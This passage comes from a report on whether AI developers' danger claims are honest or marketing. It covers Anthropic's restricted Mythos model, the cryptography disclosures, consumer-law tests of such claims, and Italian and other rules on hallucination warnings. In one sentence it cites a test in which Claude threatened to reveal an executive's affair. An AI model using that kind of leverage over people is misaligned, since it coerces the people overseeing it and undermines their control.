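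The best outside evidence came from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release. Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network had no staff defending it, and the institute cautioned that it could not say how the model would do against a well-defended target. The tests therefore confirm a large advance in ability, but they don't establish that the model could bring down a bank.

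Software makers supplied another check. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that a single version of Firefox contained fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's engineers had little reason to pretend that the flaws were real, because they had to write the fixes.

The restricted release could also benefit Anthropic commercially. Platformer lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom among the launch partners, and reports that Anthropic gave participants $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million to open-source security projects. Anthropic was therefore giving the $100 million, not receiving it as in Altman's joke. But credits cost the seller less than their face value, and they work like a free trial. Once they ran out, customers would pay five times the price of Anthropic's previous best model. Anthropic gave up sales to the general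 public but kept the customers most able to pay. A company with an ordinary model could also profit from announcing danger on those terms, so the restricted release is poor evidence that the claim was true, and the outside tests are much better evidence.

Within weeks OpenAI put a new model, GPT-5.5, on general sale with safeguards against misuse, and the AI Security Institute found it about as capable as Mythos Preview at the same kind of exercise. Anthropic had therefore described a real ability, but restricting its own model could not keep that ability off the market for long. OpenAI's decision doesn't prove that Anthropic was too cautious, because a release with safeguards can't show what would have happened without them.

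### The cryptography statement: confirmed but unmeasured

Two discoveries became public within a week, and many people confused them. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on *lattice cryptography*, the mathematics behind new encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers. One paper described a better way for a future quantum computer to attack those standards. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that a panel of outside cryptographers saw the results before publication and called the attack "galactic", meaning that it has a theoretical advantage but needs far too much computation to be practical. The attack would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. The weakest of the standards aims to be about as hard to break as a 128-bit key, which an attacker could find by trying 2¹²⁸ possibilities, so the attack is vastly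 slower than guessing such a key.

Walsh (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything*, objected the next day that security staff had wasted time on a week of panic about research with no practical effect. He was right about the practical effect, as Anthropic had already said. It is less clear who caused the panic. Walsh blames vague public statements by the companies' employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks much of the early talk came from people misreading the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that AI companies were sitting on "bombshells".

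Walsh was writing before anyone outside government knew much about the second discovery. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) revealed that AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting cryptography in use today. It urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. The same day, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA and two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic (2026) published the joint statement on its website three days later. The statement says that the weaknesses are "in the underlying mathematics and have always existed", do not affect the new standards, and have nothing to do with the lattice papers.

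The statement does badly on the first question because it refers to "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" and names no algorithm. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the discoveries merely weaken certain assumptions or break them completely. In mathematics, the nearest thing to an error rate is the amount of computation an attack needs for a given key size. Anthropic gave outsiders enough information to work this out for the lattice attack, and they found the attack harmless. Nobody has published this figure for the second discovery.

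Official confirmation partly makes up for this. Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Neither the British agency nor its American partner sells AI. But the British agency learned of the discovery from the American one, so it may not have checked it separately. Both had also been urging organisations to adopt the new standards for years, so they had no reason to play the discovery down.

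Before the joint statement appeared, Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, offered three possible explanations in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*. Somebody might have found an attack that works on ordinary computers, which would be "fairly serious" if it were efficient. They might instead have found a better attack for quantum computers, or a better way to correct errors inside them. He stressed that no public information favoured any of the three. The joint statement seems to rule out the last, since error correction is not a weakness in the mathematics of encryption. The other two differ greatly in how soon they would matter.

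The two companies are not selling access to the discovery. They advise everyone to adopt public standards that cost nothing to license, so Altman's bomb shelter is a poor description of what they are doing. But they do have an interest in how the public interprets the news. They argue in their statement that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries, which Johnson reads as resistance to limits on American AI companies' work in cryptography. Other people also had money at stake. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies rose.

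The companies lose some scientific credit by keeping the method secret, but no sales. They also promised to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. This will be expensive, though they would have had to do the work eventually. Making a false report to the NSA for publicity would be reckless, and on balance the discovery is very likely real, but how serious it is remains unknown. Readers will be better able to judge the statement once they know which algorithm is affected, what resources the attack requires and whether other cryptographers can reproduce it.

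### Is a training delay a convincing sacrifice?

On the day Anthropic published the lattice papers, it also announced measures that looked more costly. Amodei wrote in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had put off training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as intended). It also paused the general release of new leading models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

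Unlike a speech, the six-week delay could lose Anthropic revenue, because customers switch to whichever model is best. The loss would fall on Anthropic rather than on the whole industry. A company that wanted only publicity could have found cheaper ways to get it.

There are two reasons to discount the claimed delay. Outsiders don't know when Anthropic would otherwise have started training, so they can't confirm that there was a delay, let alone how long it was. Smaller-scale research also continues during a delay, and a company can use idle chips for other work, so it may lose much less than six weeks of progress.

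In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how fast AI is advancing, estimated that the announced six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of its length. This estimate measures the benefit to the world, but the delay's value as a signal depends on what Anthropic gives up. A person who gives a month's salary to an ineffective charity has still shown generosity. The estimate does weaken any claim that the delay makes the public much safer, and if Anthropic's own forecasters expected a similar result, the company should say so when it mentions the delay. The delay is stronger evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe their warnings than another essay would be, but weaker evidence than an audit that an outsider could check.

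### Could a danger claim be deceptive advertising?

A company that says its model is too dangerous to release is also saying that the model is very capable. If the model turns out to be ordinary, the capability claim is false, and the FTC could in principle apply its usual test for deception, though such a case would be difficult.

A regulator would first have to show that the statement was commercial, because American courts protect political speech much more strongly than advertising. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the Supreme Court considered whether the material was an advertisement, whether it mentioned a specific product, and whether the speaker had an economic motive. A chief executive's essay in favour of a treaty may meet only the last condition, but a launch page that describes a model and its prices can meet all three. Press releases fall in between. In 2002, California's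 highest court decided that Nike's public defence of its factory conditions could be commercial speech, because the company was describing its own business to potential customers. Nike settled before a trial. A press release about what a company's model did in tests resembles Nike's statements more than a political essay.

Materiality is harder to prove when the public cannot buy the product. The claim about Mythos Preview could not affect the public's decision to buy it, so a regulator would have to argue that the claim persuaded people to buy the company's other products, and would need a survey or sales records to support this. Materiality is easier to prove for organisations that were offered paid access, at least in America, since the European directive does not protect business customers.

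A false danger claim mostly misleads people who are not customers. Voters may support the wrong law, and officials may spend money on the wrong threat. Consumer law gives neither group a remedy. Investors who overpay for shares have one under securities law, which probably suits such disputes better.

The protection for honest opinions would cover most forecasts, such as "There is a 10% chance of catastrophe", but not a factual claim such as "Our model found thousands of serious flaws". Lawyers would therefore focus on test results rather than forecasts. Puffery would also be an awkward defence, because the company would have to argue that no reasonable person should have taken its warning seriously.

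No authority appears to have brought a case against a seller for exaggerating the dangers of its own AI. None of the FTC cases covered earlier involved such a claim. Regulators may hesitate partly because a successful case could lead companies to keep quiet about real risks.

The law can penalize sellers who invent a danger to sell the fix. In 2019 the retailer Office Depot paid the FTC $25 million, and its software supplier paid $10 million, over free computer check-ups that told customers their machines had signs of infection regardless of what the scan found. Customers then paid for repairs. This is close to Altman's accusation. The FTC could apply the same reasoning to an AI company that told a bank its model had found flaws in the bank's software, then charged to repair flaws that did not exist. Such a case against Anthropic over Mythos Preview is unlikely to succeed, given the patches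 to real software.

California has a more direct rule in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from those models, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The wording covers exaggerated risks, though legislators were presumably thinking of companies that hide them. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that announces a danger should keep the test results that led it to do so.

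## Whether talk of danger wins customers

People who describe claims of AI danger as marketing imply that the claims lead somebody to buy more, but they seldom specify who. A claim that excites a fund manager could put off a parent choosing a homework helper, so evidence about one audience may not apply to another.

### Four audiences

For consumers, the best evidence would be whether people who have heard a company's danger claim subscribe, or keep subscribing, more often than similar people who haven't. What people say they would buy is weaker evidence, and whether they recognise the company's name is weaker still.

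Business buyers often try a product before signing a contract, and several people may have to approve it. A danger claim might get a supplier onto the shortlist and then lose it the contract when the legal department reads it. Buyers' records of which suppliers they considered, what they wrote about each one and what they finally paid would show whether this happens. The effect also depends on the product. The hacking ability that leads Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos may also make a bank want to use it to search its software for flaws, but that ability is of no use to a bank that needs meeting summaries.

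Investors pay for future profits, and a technology that could upend the economy may look profitable to them even if the public hates it. Researchers can compare the change in a listed company's share price after a claim with the changes at similar companies. If its shares rise 3% while the others rise 2%, the claim might explain the extra percentage point, unless the shares often move that much on an ordinary day. Researchers can't do this for the two best-known cases, because OpenAI had no listed shares when it held back GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic had none when it restricted Mythos in April 2026.

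The press is the easiest audience to study because researchers can count the articles about a launch with a danger claim and compare them with the coverage of a similar model launched without one. Danger claims get headlines, as GPT-2 showed, but Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials did too, so there are other ways to get attention. People who read an alarming article also don't necessarily become customers.

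### What consumer advertisements say

Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found that their themes were entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. If danger sold subscriptions, we would expect to see it in these advertisements. Recent AI commercials encourage people to let AI organise a book club, write a child's fan letter or handle a eulogy. Serazio argues that advertisers have to present AI as an authentic part of ordinary life because people associate "artificial" with "fake".

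Companies spend a lot on these commercials and could mention the end of the world if they thought it would help. That they don't counts against the simplest version of the argument, at least for consumers. Serazio still counts talk of doom as part of the sale, because people will let AI into every part of their lives only if they believe it is extraordinarily good. On this account, executives' interviews make AI seem powerful and the commercials make it seem homey. That could be true, but the commercials can't confirm it, because the theory is compatible with commercials that mention danger and with ones that don't. A better test would compare whether people buy more after seeing both a commercial and a danger claim than after seeing only the commercial.

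Commercials show only what marketers believe will work. *Commercials for AI* (2025), by UserTesting, a company that sells this kind of research, recorded viewers' reactions to several leading AI advertisements. The most popular ones told relatable stories about how AI can help people, and viewers wanted more specific information about how to use it. Nothing in these reactions suggests that viewers wanted more talk of danger, though people may like a commercial without buying the product.

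### Warnings that make a product more attractive

Older research on other products gives the marketing argument some support. *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (Steinhart, Carmon and Trope, 2013) describes an experiment in which 71 smokers in Israel saw an advertisement for an unfamiliar cigarette brand, which for half of them included a warning about the risks of smoking. They could then order packs at $2 each, for delivery either within a day or in three months. In a second experiment, 74 women saw an advertisement for an artificial sweetener, with or without a warning, and could order some either immediately or two weeks later.

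| Average number of packs ordered | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, delivery within a day | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| Cigarettes, delivery in three months | 0.87 | 5.16 |
| Sweetener, offered immediately | 5.50 | 0.33 |
| Sweetener, offered two weeks later | 0.80 | 2.92 |

The warnings reduced orders when people decided on the spot for immediate delivery, but increased them when there was a delay before the decision or between the decision and delivery. Steinhart and colleagues explain that a warning draws attention to the harm but also makes the advertisement look honest, because it gives both sides. They argue that a delay makes people think in more general terms, so they focus less on the harm but still see the advertisement as honest. In a third experiment, on a hair-loss medicine, men who had seen a warning two weeks earlier rated the advertisement's trustworthiness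 at 4.88 out of 7, compared with 3.35 for men who had seen no warning. Immediately after viewing, the two groups' ratings were almost the same. People's memories also seem to become more general with time. General recollections, such as having seen a warning, made up 21% of the total soon after people saw the sweetener advertisement and 63% days later.

These experiments were small, typically with fewer than twenty people per group, and order sizes varied widely. Smokers who saw the warning and expected delivery in three months ordered an average of 5.16 packs, with a standard deviation of 7.38, so a few large orders probably account for much of the difference. Several other comparisons only just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The finding needs to be replicated in a much larger study before any company or regulator relies on it.

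Other research has tested the idea of "forbidden fruit", that people want something more because they have been told to avoid it. In experiments in the 1990s, the psychologist Brad Bushman and colleagues found that warning labels could make violent television programmes and full-fat cream cheese more appealing, while labels that only gave information had less of this effect. Dutch researchers later found that age ratings could make video games more appealing to children and teenagers.

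Neither effect transfers easily to AI. The one Steinhart and colleagues found depends on the harm being a side effect, a secondary matter that fades from memory, and human extinction is not secondary. It also works by making the seller look honest, not the product powerful. A large study that found the same pattern for chatbots would therefore support the idea that warnings earn trust, but not Serazio's idea that they advertise strength. "AI can make mistakes" is more like a side-effect warning, but users see it again whenever they open the chatbot, so the delay the effect requires is missing.

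It may also matter whether a warning is voluntary. AI companies choose to talk about danger, and a voluntary warning might look more honest than a compulsory one, or more suspicious. Steinhart and colleagues tried to test this in pilot studies but failed, because most participants didn't believe that the advertiser had volunteered the warning.

The forbidden fruit effect applies better to restricted models than to speeches about AI's dangers. Some people will want a model more because only selected companies may use it. But they can't buy it, so the seller gains only if they buy one of its other products or are still interested when the seller lifts the restriction.

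### What people think of AI and what they use

Many people dislike AI and use it anyway. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. Forty per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next twenty years, while 16% expected a positive one. Yet 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew had changed the wording of the question slightly. Adults under 30 were the most likely both to expect a negative effect (48%) and to use a chatbot (66%).

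So alarm does not reliably keep people away, but that doesn't show that it attracts them. Young people may use chatbots because chatbots are useful for their studies or jobs, and may be pessimistic because they see the effects there.

Pew also asked people who never use chatbots why they don't. In *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), 60% cited lack of interest as a major reason, 54% cited worry about their personal information, and 45% cited distrust of the answers. A company that wants these people as customers would probably do better to protect their data and make fewer errors than to stress or play down the dangers of superintelligence. But catastrophic danger was not among the five reasons the survey offered, so we can't tell how many people it keeps away.

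Even the word "AI" may put buyers off. In experiments, Dogan Gursoy and colleagues described the same products and services either as using AI or as "high tech". Gursoy told Fortune (2024) that mentioning AI lowered people's intention to buy "in every single case", and attributes this to lower emotional trust. The experiments are more than two years old and measured intentions rather than purchases, and a chatbot company can hardly avoid mentioning AI. Still, if the word makes people hesitate, a seller cannot assume that a warning about the technology will encourage them.

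*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) provides the best evidence for a link between mystery and demand. Across seven studies, people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. Most people surveyed had expected the opposite, and all 36 senior executives asked at a European insurance company would have aimed AI products at customers who knew more. People who knew less were more likely to think of AI as magical and feel awe at it, which statistically explained their greater willingness to use it. For tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, people who knew more were the more willing users.

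A danger claim could plausibly add to people's awe of AI, but one of the studies, which tested 1,000 people, separated awe from fear. People who scored lower on its 17-question test of AI knowledge were more afraid of AI's effect on humanity and thought AI *less* capable, yet they were slightly more receptive to it. The link between low knowledge and receptivity became stronger when Tully and colleagues controlled for fear and perceived ability, which suggests that fear and doubts about AI's ability together made these people less receptive than they would otherwise have been. Ten more correct answers went with a drop of only about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale of receptivity. The researchers didn't change what anyone knew or feared, so their results can't show how a frightening announcement would affect receptivity.

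### Experiments on claims about AI

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the experiment that comes closest to testing a danger claim, though it mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as "the model thinks", changes people's opinions. This wording made little or no difference. To check that reading could change opinions at all, the researchers also gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet containing excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and Anthropic's own report on a test in which Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

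Afterwards, the readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The first result is very solid, but the second is less certain because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading.

The questions that matter for the marketing argument were about whether AI would match or replace doctors, teachers and other experts. Hou and colleagues combined six of these into one measure, and the data were about seven times more likely if the packet had no effect on that measure than if it had one. Readers came away more worried about AI but apparently no more impressed by it. A single experiment with 97 people doesn't rule out a modest effect, and the results were inconclusive on some of the individual questions, including whether AI would equal doctors. The packet also mixed a developer's report with other people's warnings, and participants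 had no chance to buy anything.

Even if a danger claim made a product seem more capable, people might not trust it more. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users an assistant that displayed either one function or three. Three functions made it seem more versatile, but did not reliably change how intelligent or trustworthy people thought it was. A claim that a model can break into any browser is a much stronger signal than two extra functions, so it might have more effect. Warnings about a product's everyday faults seem to discourage use. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), specific labels on a flattering chatbot slightly reduced how likely people said they were to return to it.

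None of these experiments tested how a developer's claim that its own product is dangerous affects purchases, and no published experiment appears to have done so.

### Sales and investment after famous warnings

AI companies have often received investment after making danger claims, but this doesn't prove that the claims attracted it. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company that July. But OpenAI had created a profit-making arm in March to raise capital, and Microsoft already knew the company well because OpenAI had used its cloud service since 2016. An email from June 2019, released in the US antitrust case against Google, is better evidence of Microsoft's reasons. In it, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wrote that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft was behind Google in training AI models. The headlines about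 GPT-2 may have helped OpenAI a little, but Microsoft had a strong reason to invest without them.

The next famous warnings came in 2023, with the call for a moratorium in March and the statement on extinction in May. Investment in generative AI soared that year, but the boom began before the warnings. Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January, two months after ChatGPT appeared. The share of American adults who use ChatGPT grew from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues, but the product also improved in those years and its competitors advertised heavily. Claude had reached only 6% of adults by February 2026, although its maker, Anthropic, is probably the company best known for warnings. That low share isn't proof that the warnings failed, because Anthropic concentrates on business customers.

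By August 2026, four months after it announced Mythos, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion. A large technical advance can lead to both danger claims and higher sales, so the revenue figure doesn't show that the announcement won customers. Revenue might have risen just as fast, or faster, if Anthropic had said nothing about danger.

Comparing Mythos with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had about the same hacking ability, would remove some of this difficulty. But OpenAI put its model on general sale and Anthropic did not, so any difference in revenue would reflect who could buy as well as what the companies said. The warnings people remember also come mostly from companies that became famous, and are unlikely to include those of a small company that frightened its customers away.

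### An experiment that would answer the question

An experiment could separate the claim from the product by offering everyone the same model. Researchers would randomly show people one of four versions of its sales page:

- a plain description of what the model does;
- the description plus a specific test result that shows its ability;
- the description plus a warning from the developer that the model could cause serious harm;
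- the description with both the test result and the warning.

Comparing the third version with the first would show whether people assume a dangerous model is a capable one. Comparing the fourth with the second would show whether the danger claim adds anything when people already know how capable the model is. Each participant would receive $30, to keep or to spend on a month's subscription, and would rate the model's ability and trustworthiness. Half would get the offer immediately and half two weeks later, in case warnings make AI more attractive with time, as they did for cigarettes. The danger claim would have to be true, and everyone should see it before a subscription starts.

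The experiment would need roughly 30,000 people, split into eight groups, and would cost $900,000 in payments. If 10% of people subscribe after reading the plain page, each group needs about 3,800 people for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%. An AI company could run the experiment for far less by varying the page it shows visitors to its own website, but outsiders should have the plan in advance and the right to publish the result.

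If a warning about an AI model's dangers increased purchases in an experiment with consumers, critics would have good evidence that such warnings help sell AI products to them. If the warning made the model seem more capable but reduced purchases, critics would be right about how it affects consumers' impressions but wrong that it increases sales. Testing the effect on business buyers would require a separate experiment with purchasing managers and a product they might really order. To test the effect on investors, researchers could ask professionals to value the same company from two sets of documents, one with the chief executive's warnings and one without.

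## Writing warnings into the product

Few chatbot users read system cards or follow executives' speeches, so the warning most of them see is the line under the text box. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, has examined such lines in unusual detail. It investigated three companies: DeepSeek of China, Mistral of France, and Scaleup, a Turkish firm whose app NOVA AI gives access to other companies' chatbots. It suspected each of not telling consumers clearly enough about *hallucinations*, which are inaccurate, misleading or invented statements in an AI's answers.

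When the authority opened the DeepSeek case in April 2025, the only notice it had found in the chat window was "AI-generated, for reference only". It objected that the notice was too generic to tell an average consumer that an answer might be false, and that it was in English even when the user wrote in Italian. AGCOM's *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), a decision by Italy's separate communications regulator, quotes the authority's objections at length. The home, registration and login pages had no warning. DeepSeek's terms of use did admit that answers "may contain errors or omissions", but they too were only in English, and a user had to scroll to the bottom of the home page to find the link.

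DeepSeek is free, but the authority treated choosing it over a competitor as a commercial decision, which people would make on a false basis if they thought its answers were fully reliable. DeepSeek replied that it already warned users enough, since it also put a similar notice inside answers on sensitive topics. It added that no AI company knew how to eliminate hallucinations.

DeepSeek offered a set of changes, and in December 2025 AGCM (2025) made them binding without ruling on who was right. The authority closed all three cases by accepting commitments, without finding an infringement, according to its *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026). The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* reports that none of the companies was fined. If DeepSeek breaks its commitments, the authority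 can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million. The decision doesn't bind other AI companies, as GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, points out, but it shows them what one regulator will accept. The authority judged the new notices by their wording and appearance, and its decisions on DeepSeek and Mistral cite no tests on users.

### Which risk to name

A short notice has room for one risk, perhaps two. The best choice is a fairly common risk that does real damage and that the user can do something about. For a general chatbot, this is usually a wrong answer. For a program that makes purchases, it may be an order that nobody can cancel, and for a companion chatbot, it may be a lonely user becoming dependent on the chatbot.

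NOVA AI's website called it "a revolutionary AI chatbot developed on GPT-4o & Gemini", according to AGCOM's *Delibera 80/26/CONS* (2026). The authority also complained that consumers could not tell which chatbots they would reach or what NOVA added. Scaleup now has to explain that NOVA is a single interface to several chatbots and does not combine or process their answers. Someone about to pay for NOVA probably needs that information more than a warning about mistakes, because some of the same chatbots are available free from the companies that make them.

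The commercial argument against naming any risk is that a competitor who keeps quiet looks safer. A regulator can remove this disadvantage by requiring every company to disclose the same thing, but the Italian cases bound only three companies.

### How specific to be

In English, DeepSeek's new notice reads: "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies." The authority approved of the word "always" and of the open reference to inaccuracies. The notice is clearly better than "for reference only", which doesn't tell the reader what might be wrong or what to do. But "inaccuracies" is a mild word for an invented court case, and a user who expects a slightly wrong date may not think to check whether the case exists.

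Mistral promised two versions of the disclaimer for its chatbot, Le Chat. The web version says that Le Chat can make mistakes and that users should check the answers. The phone version, which has less space, reads "Possible errors in the answers", followed by a link. AGCM (2026) describes both as a clear invitation to verify the answers, but the phone version contains no such invitation. "Check the answers" would have been shorter and more useful, since people in Kelley and colleagues' survey found that part of the warning most helpful.

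A more specific notice might be "This chatbot sometimes invents court cases. Look up each one before you rely on it." A tenant preparing for a hearing could act on this immediately, but the company needs test results to support it and must revise it when the model changes. Some users will also assume that anything the notice leaves out is safe, so a warning about court cases could make them trust the chatbot's account of a statute too much. The notice will put some people off, including people whose questions the chatbot would have answered well. A company can limit these problems by keeping the permanent notice general and adding specific warnings when it knows what the user is asking about.

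### Where to put it

Before registering, a user can still go elsewhere without losing anything, and a customer has not yet paid. DeepSeek must therefore place its warning above the "Register" button. Anyone who leaves because the product makes mistakes had misunderstood what they were about to join, so sellers' worry about losing sign-ups is a weak objection. A better one is that someone who registers in March will have forgotten the warning when they ask about a rash in June. DeepSeek's warning also comes straight after a sentence about accepting the terms of use and privacy policy, where many people stop reading.

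A notice under the chat box is always visible and interrupts nobody, so it should reduce use of the product very little. But regular users soon stop noticing it. The Italian authority took colour, font and size into account, and Mistral promised enough contrast between text and background. Both companies' notices link to their terms, which explain the problem in more detail. Mistral's terms, for example, tell users not to treat its products as their only source of truth or as a substitute for legal, tax or medical advice. Links are useful for detail, but few people will click them, so the notice has to make sense on its own.

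A warning inside the answer appears next to the statement it concerns, and may stay with the text when the user copies it into an email. DeepSeek must add one to answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. To do this, the software has to recognise the subject, and it can easily miss that a question like "Can I take two of these?" is medical. These warnings are also the most annoying kind, because they lengthen every answer and push the useful part down the screen.

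### When to show it

How often a chatbot should warn its users depends partly on where its errors occur. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's answers contain a serious error, and that half of these errors are in the 10% of answers about health, law and money. If the chatbot attaches a warning to every answer, 49 out of 50 warnings will be unnecessary. If it attaches one only to the sensitive answers, one in ten warnings will accompany a serious error, which gives users a much better reason to pay attention. But the second policy leaves half of the errors without a warning, so the permanent line is still needed.

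Designers can calculate how much of users' time warnings take. If closing a pop-up takes three seconds, a service that shows one with each of its ten million daily answers would take up more than 8,000 hours of its users' time a day. Such a pop-up is hard to justify for recipe suggestions but reasonable before an AI agent transfers somebody's savings.

A warning that discourages people from using a product can harm them as well as the seller. If it stops people from asking an AI about their symptoms, it will protect some of them from bad advice, but it will also stop someone who would have learned to call an ambulance for chest pain and a numb arm. This matters less for people who can easily see a doctor. A company that measures only how many users a warning drives away can't distinguish those it protected from those it harmed, so it also needs to find out what they did instead.

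### In which language

The warning should be in the language of the conversation. DeepSeek's and Mistral's chatbots both responded in good Italian, but their warnings were not in Italian. Mistral's help page about hallucinations seemed to be available only in English and French, according to AGCOM's *Delibera 307/25/CONS* (2025). Mistral argued that everybody knows AI systems hallucinate, and that Italian consumer law did not apply before 29 May 2025 because it had not actively offered Le Chat to Italians until then. The authority opened its case five days after that date, and Mistral agreed to translate its whole website.

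The companies use different signals to choose the language of their warnings and terms. DeepSeek's chat notice switches to Italian when the user types in Italian, while its terms appear in Italian when the user's internet address is Italian. Mistral uses the language setting of the browser or app, so an Italian whose browser is set to English could hold a conversation with Le Chat in Italian above an English warning. Typed language is the better signal because it shows what language the person is reading, but it isn't available until they type something. A sensible design would use the browser setting at first and then switch to the language of the conversation.

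Translating a warning costs little compared with building a chatbot. Keeping dozens of versions equally strong is harder, because "check" can easily become "you may wish to check" in another language. A native speaker should compare each version with the original whenever the company changes the warning.

### Who may remove it

Several people may want a warning removed. A nurse who uses a chatbot all day will be tired of seeing the warning, and a business that builds the chatbot into its website may think it looks unprofessional. A product manager at the company that makes the chatbot may find that it keeps users longer without the warning.

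Letting users hide a reminder they have read many times saves them time and may help them notice new ones. But the setting should not carry over to another person on a shared computer, or to a more dangerous subject. Business customers have a weaker case for removing warnings, because the people who would lose the warning are not the ones asking for its removal. The seller's contract can let these customers reword a warning without weakening it. Inside the seller's company, whoever approved the warning should also approve its removal and record the reason. Otherwise, a team running an experiment to increase use could quietly delete it.

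DeepSeek has given up most of this freedom because its commitments have no end date. The authority can reopen the case if the facts change, so DeepSeek might later argue that its models no longer need the notice. So far the company has promised only to reduce hallucinations by filtering its training data, training on specialised questions and answers, and giving its models access to current sources.

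A website that only hosts AI content made by somebody else has no duty under the EU's AI Act to label it. The European Commission (2026) strongly encourages such websites to keep any existing label, and suggests that publishers use contracts to require their distributors to display it.

### What the law requires companies to disclose

Most of the new disclosure rules are about whether the user is talking to a machine, not whether the machine is reliable. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The rule is partly meant to prevent over-reliance, but a company can comply without mentioning errors. The label "AI-generated, for reference only" might come close to satisfying Article 50 for a reader of English, although the Italian authority thought it inadequate under consumer law.

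Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU postponed parts of the Act that summer in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the package delayed only one Article 50 duty, which is to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. That extension covered systems already on the market and ended on 2 December 2026.

People must receive the notice from the start of their first interaction, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The law firm Stephenson Harwood lists acceptable forms from the guidelines, including a plain message at the start of a session and a permanent badge near the text box. A clause in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the product an "assistant". AI agents must also disclose whom they are acting for and identify themselves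 again to that person at key steps, such as when asking for authorisation.

California's SB 243, in effect since 1 January 2026, covers *companion chatbots*, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must clearly disclose that it is artificial. When the company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose this regardless and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, which is closer to an ordinary product warning. The company needs a published procedure for dealing with suicidal users, and from July 2027 it must report on this to the state every year.

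New York's law on AI companions came into force on 5 November 2025. It requires a notice to users of any age that they are not communicating with a human, even if they already know. The notice must appear when an interaction begins and again every three hours if it continues. The opening notice is required no more than once a day. A separate New York law, in force since June 2026, requires advertisers to disclose computer-generated performers in their advertisements.

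| Rule | What users must learn | When | Possible cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | They are dealing with AI, unless obvious | Start of first interaction | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California SB 243 | The chatbot is not human, if they could be misled or are known minors | For known minors, also every three hours | Private lawsuits for at least $1,000 per violation |
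| New York companion law | They are not talking to a human | Start of interaction, then every three hours | Up to $15,000 a day |
| DeepSeek's Italian commitments | Answers may be inaccurate | At registration and permanently in the chat | Up to €10 million |

The three-hour interval is a compromise between protecting users and not annoying them, and it may be too long. A teenager who talks to a companion for two hours every evening will never see the reminder. Reminding people that a chatbot isn't human also has limited value if they already know this and have become attached to it anyway.

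Companies may have to satisfy more than one regulator about the same notice. Italy's communications regulator refused to advise on the DeepSeek case because it thought the case fell under its own jurisdiction, arguing that DeepSeek works like a search engine and comes under the EU's Digital Services Act. The competition authority disagreed. It typed "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into both Google and DeepSeek. Google returned a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek answered that it was well and asked how the user was. The communications regulator has reserved the right to act separately.

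### Why medical disclaimers became rarer

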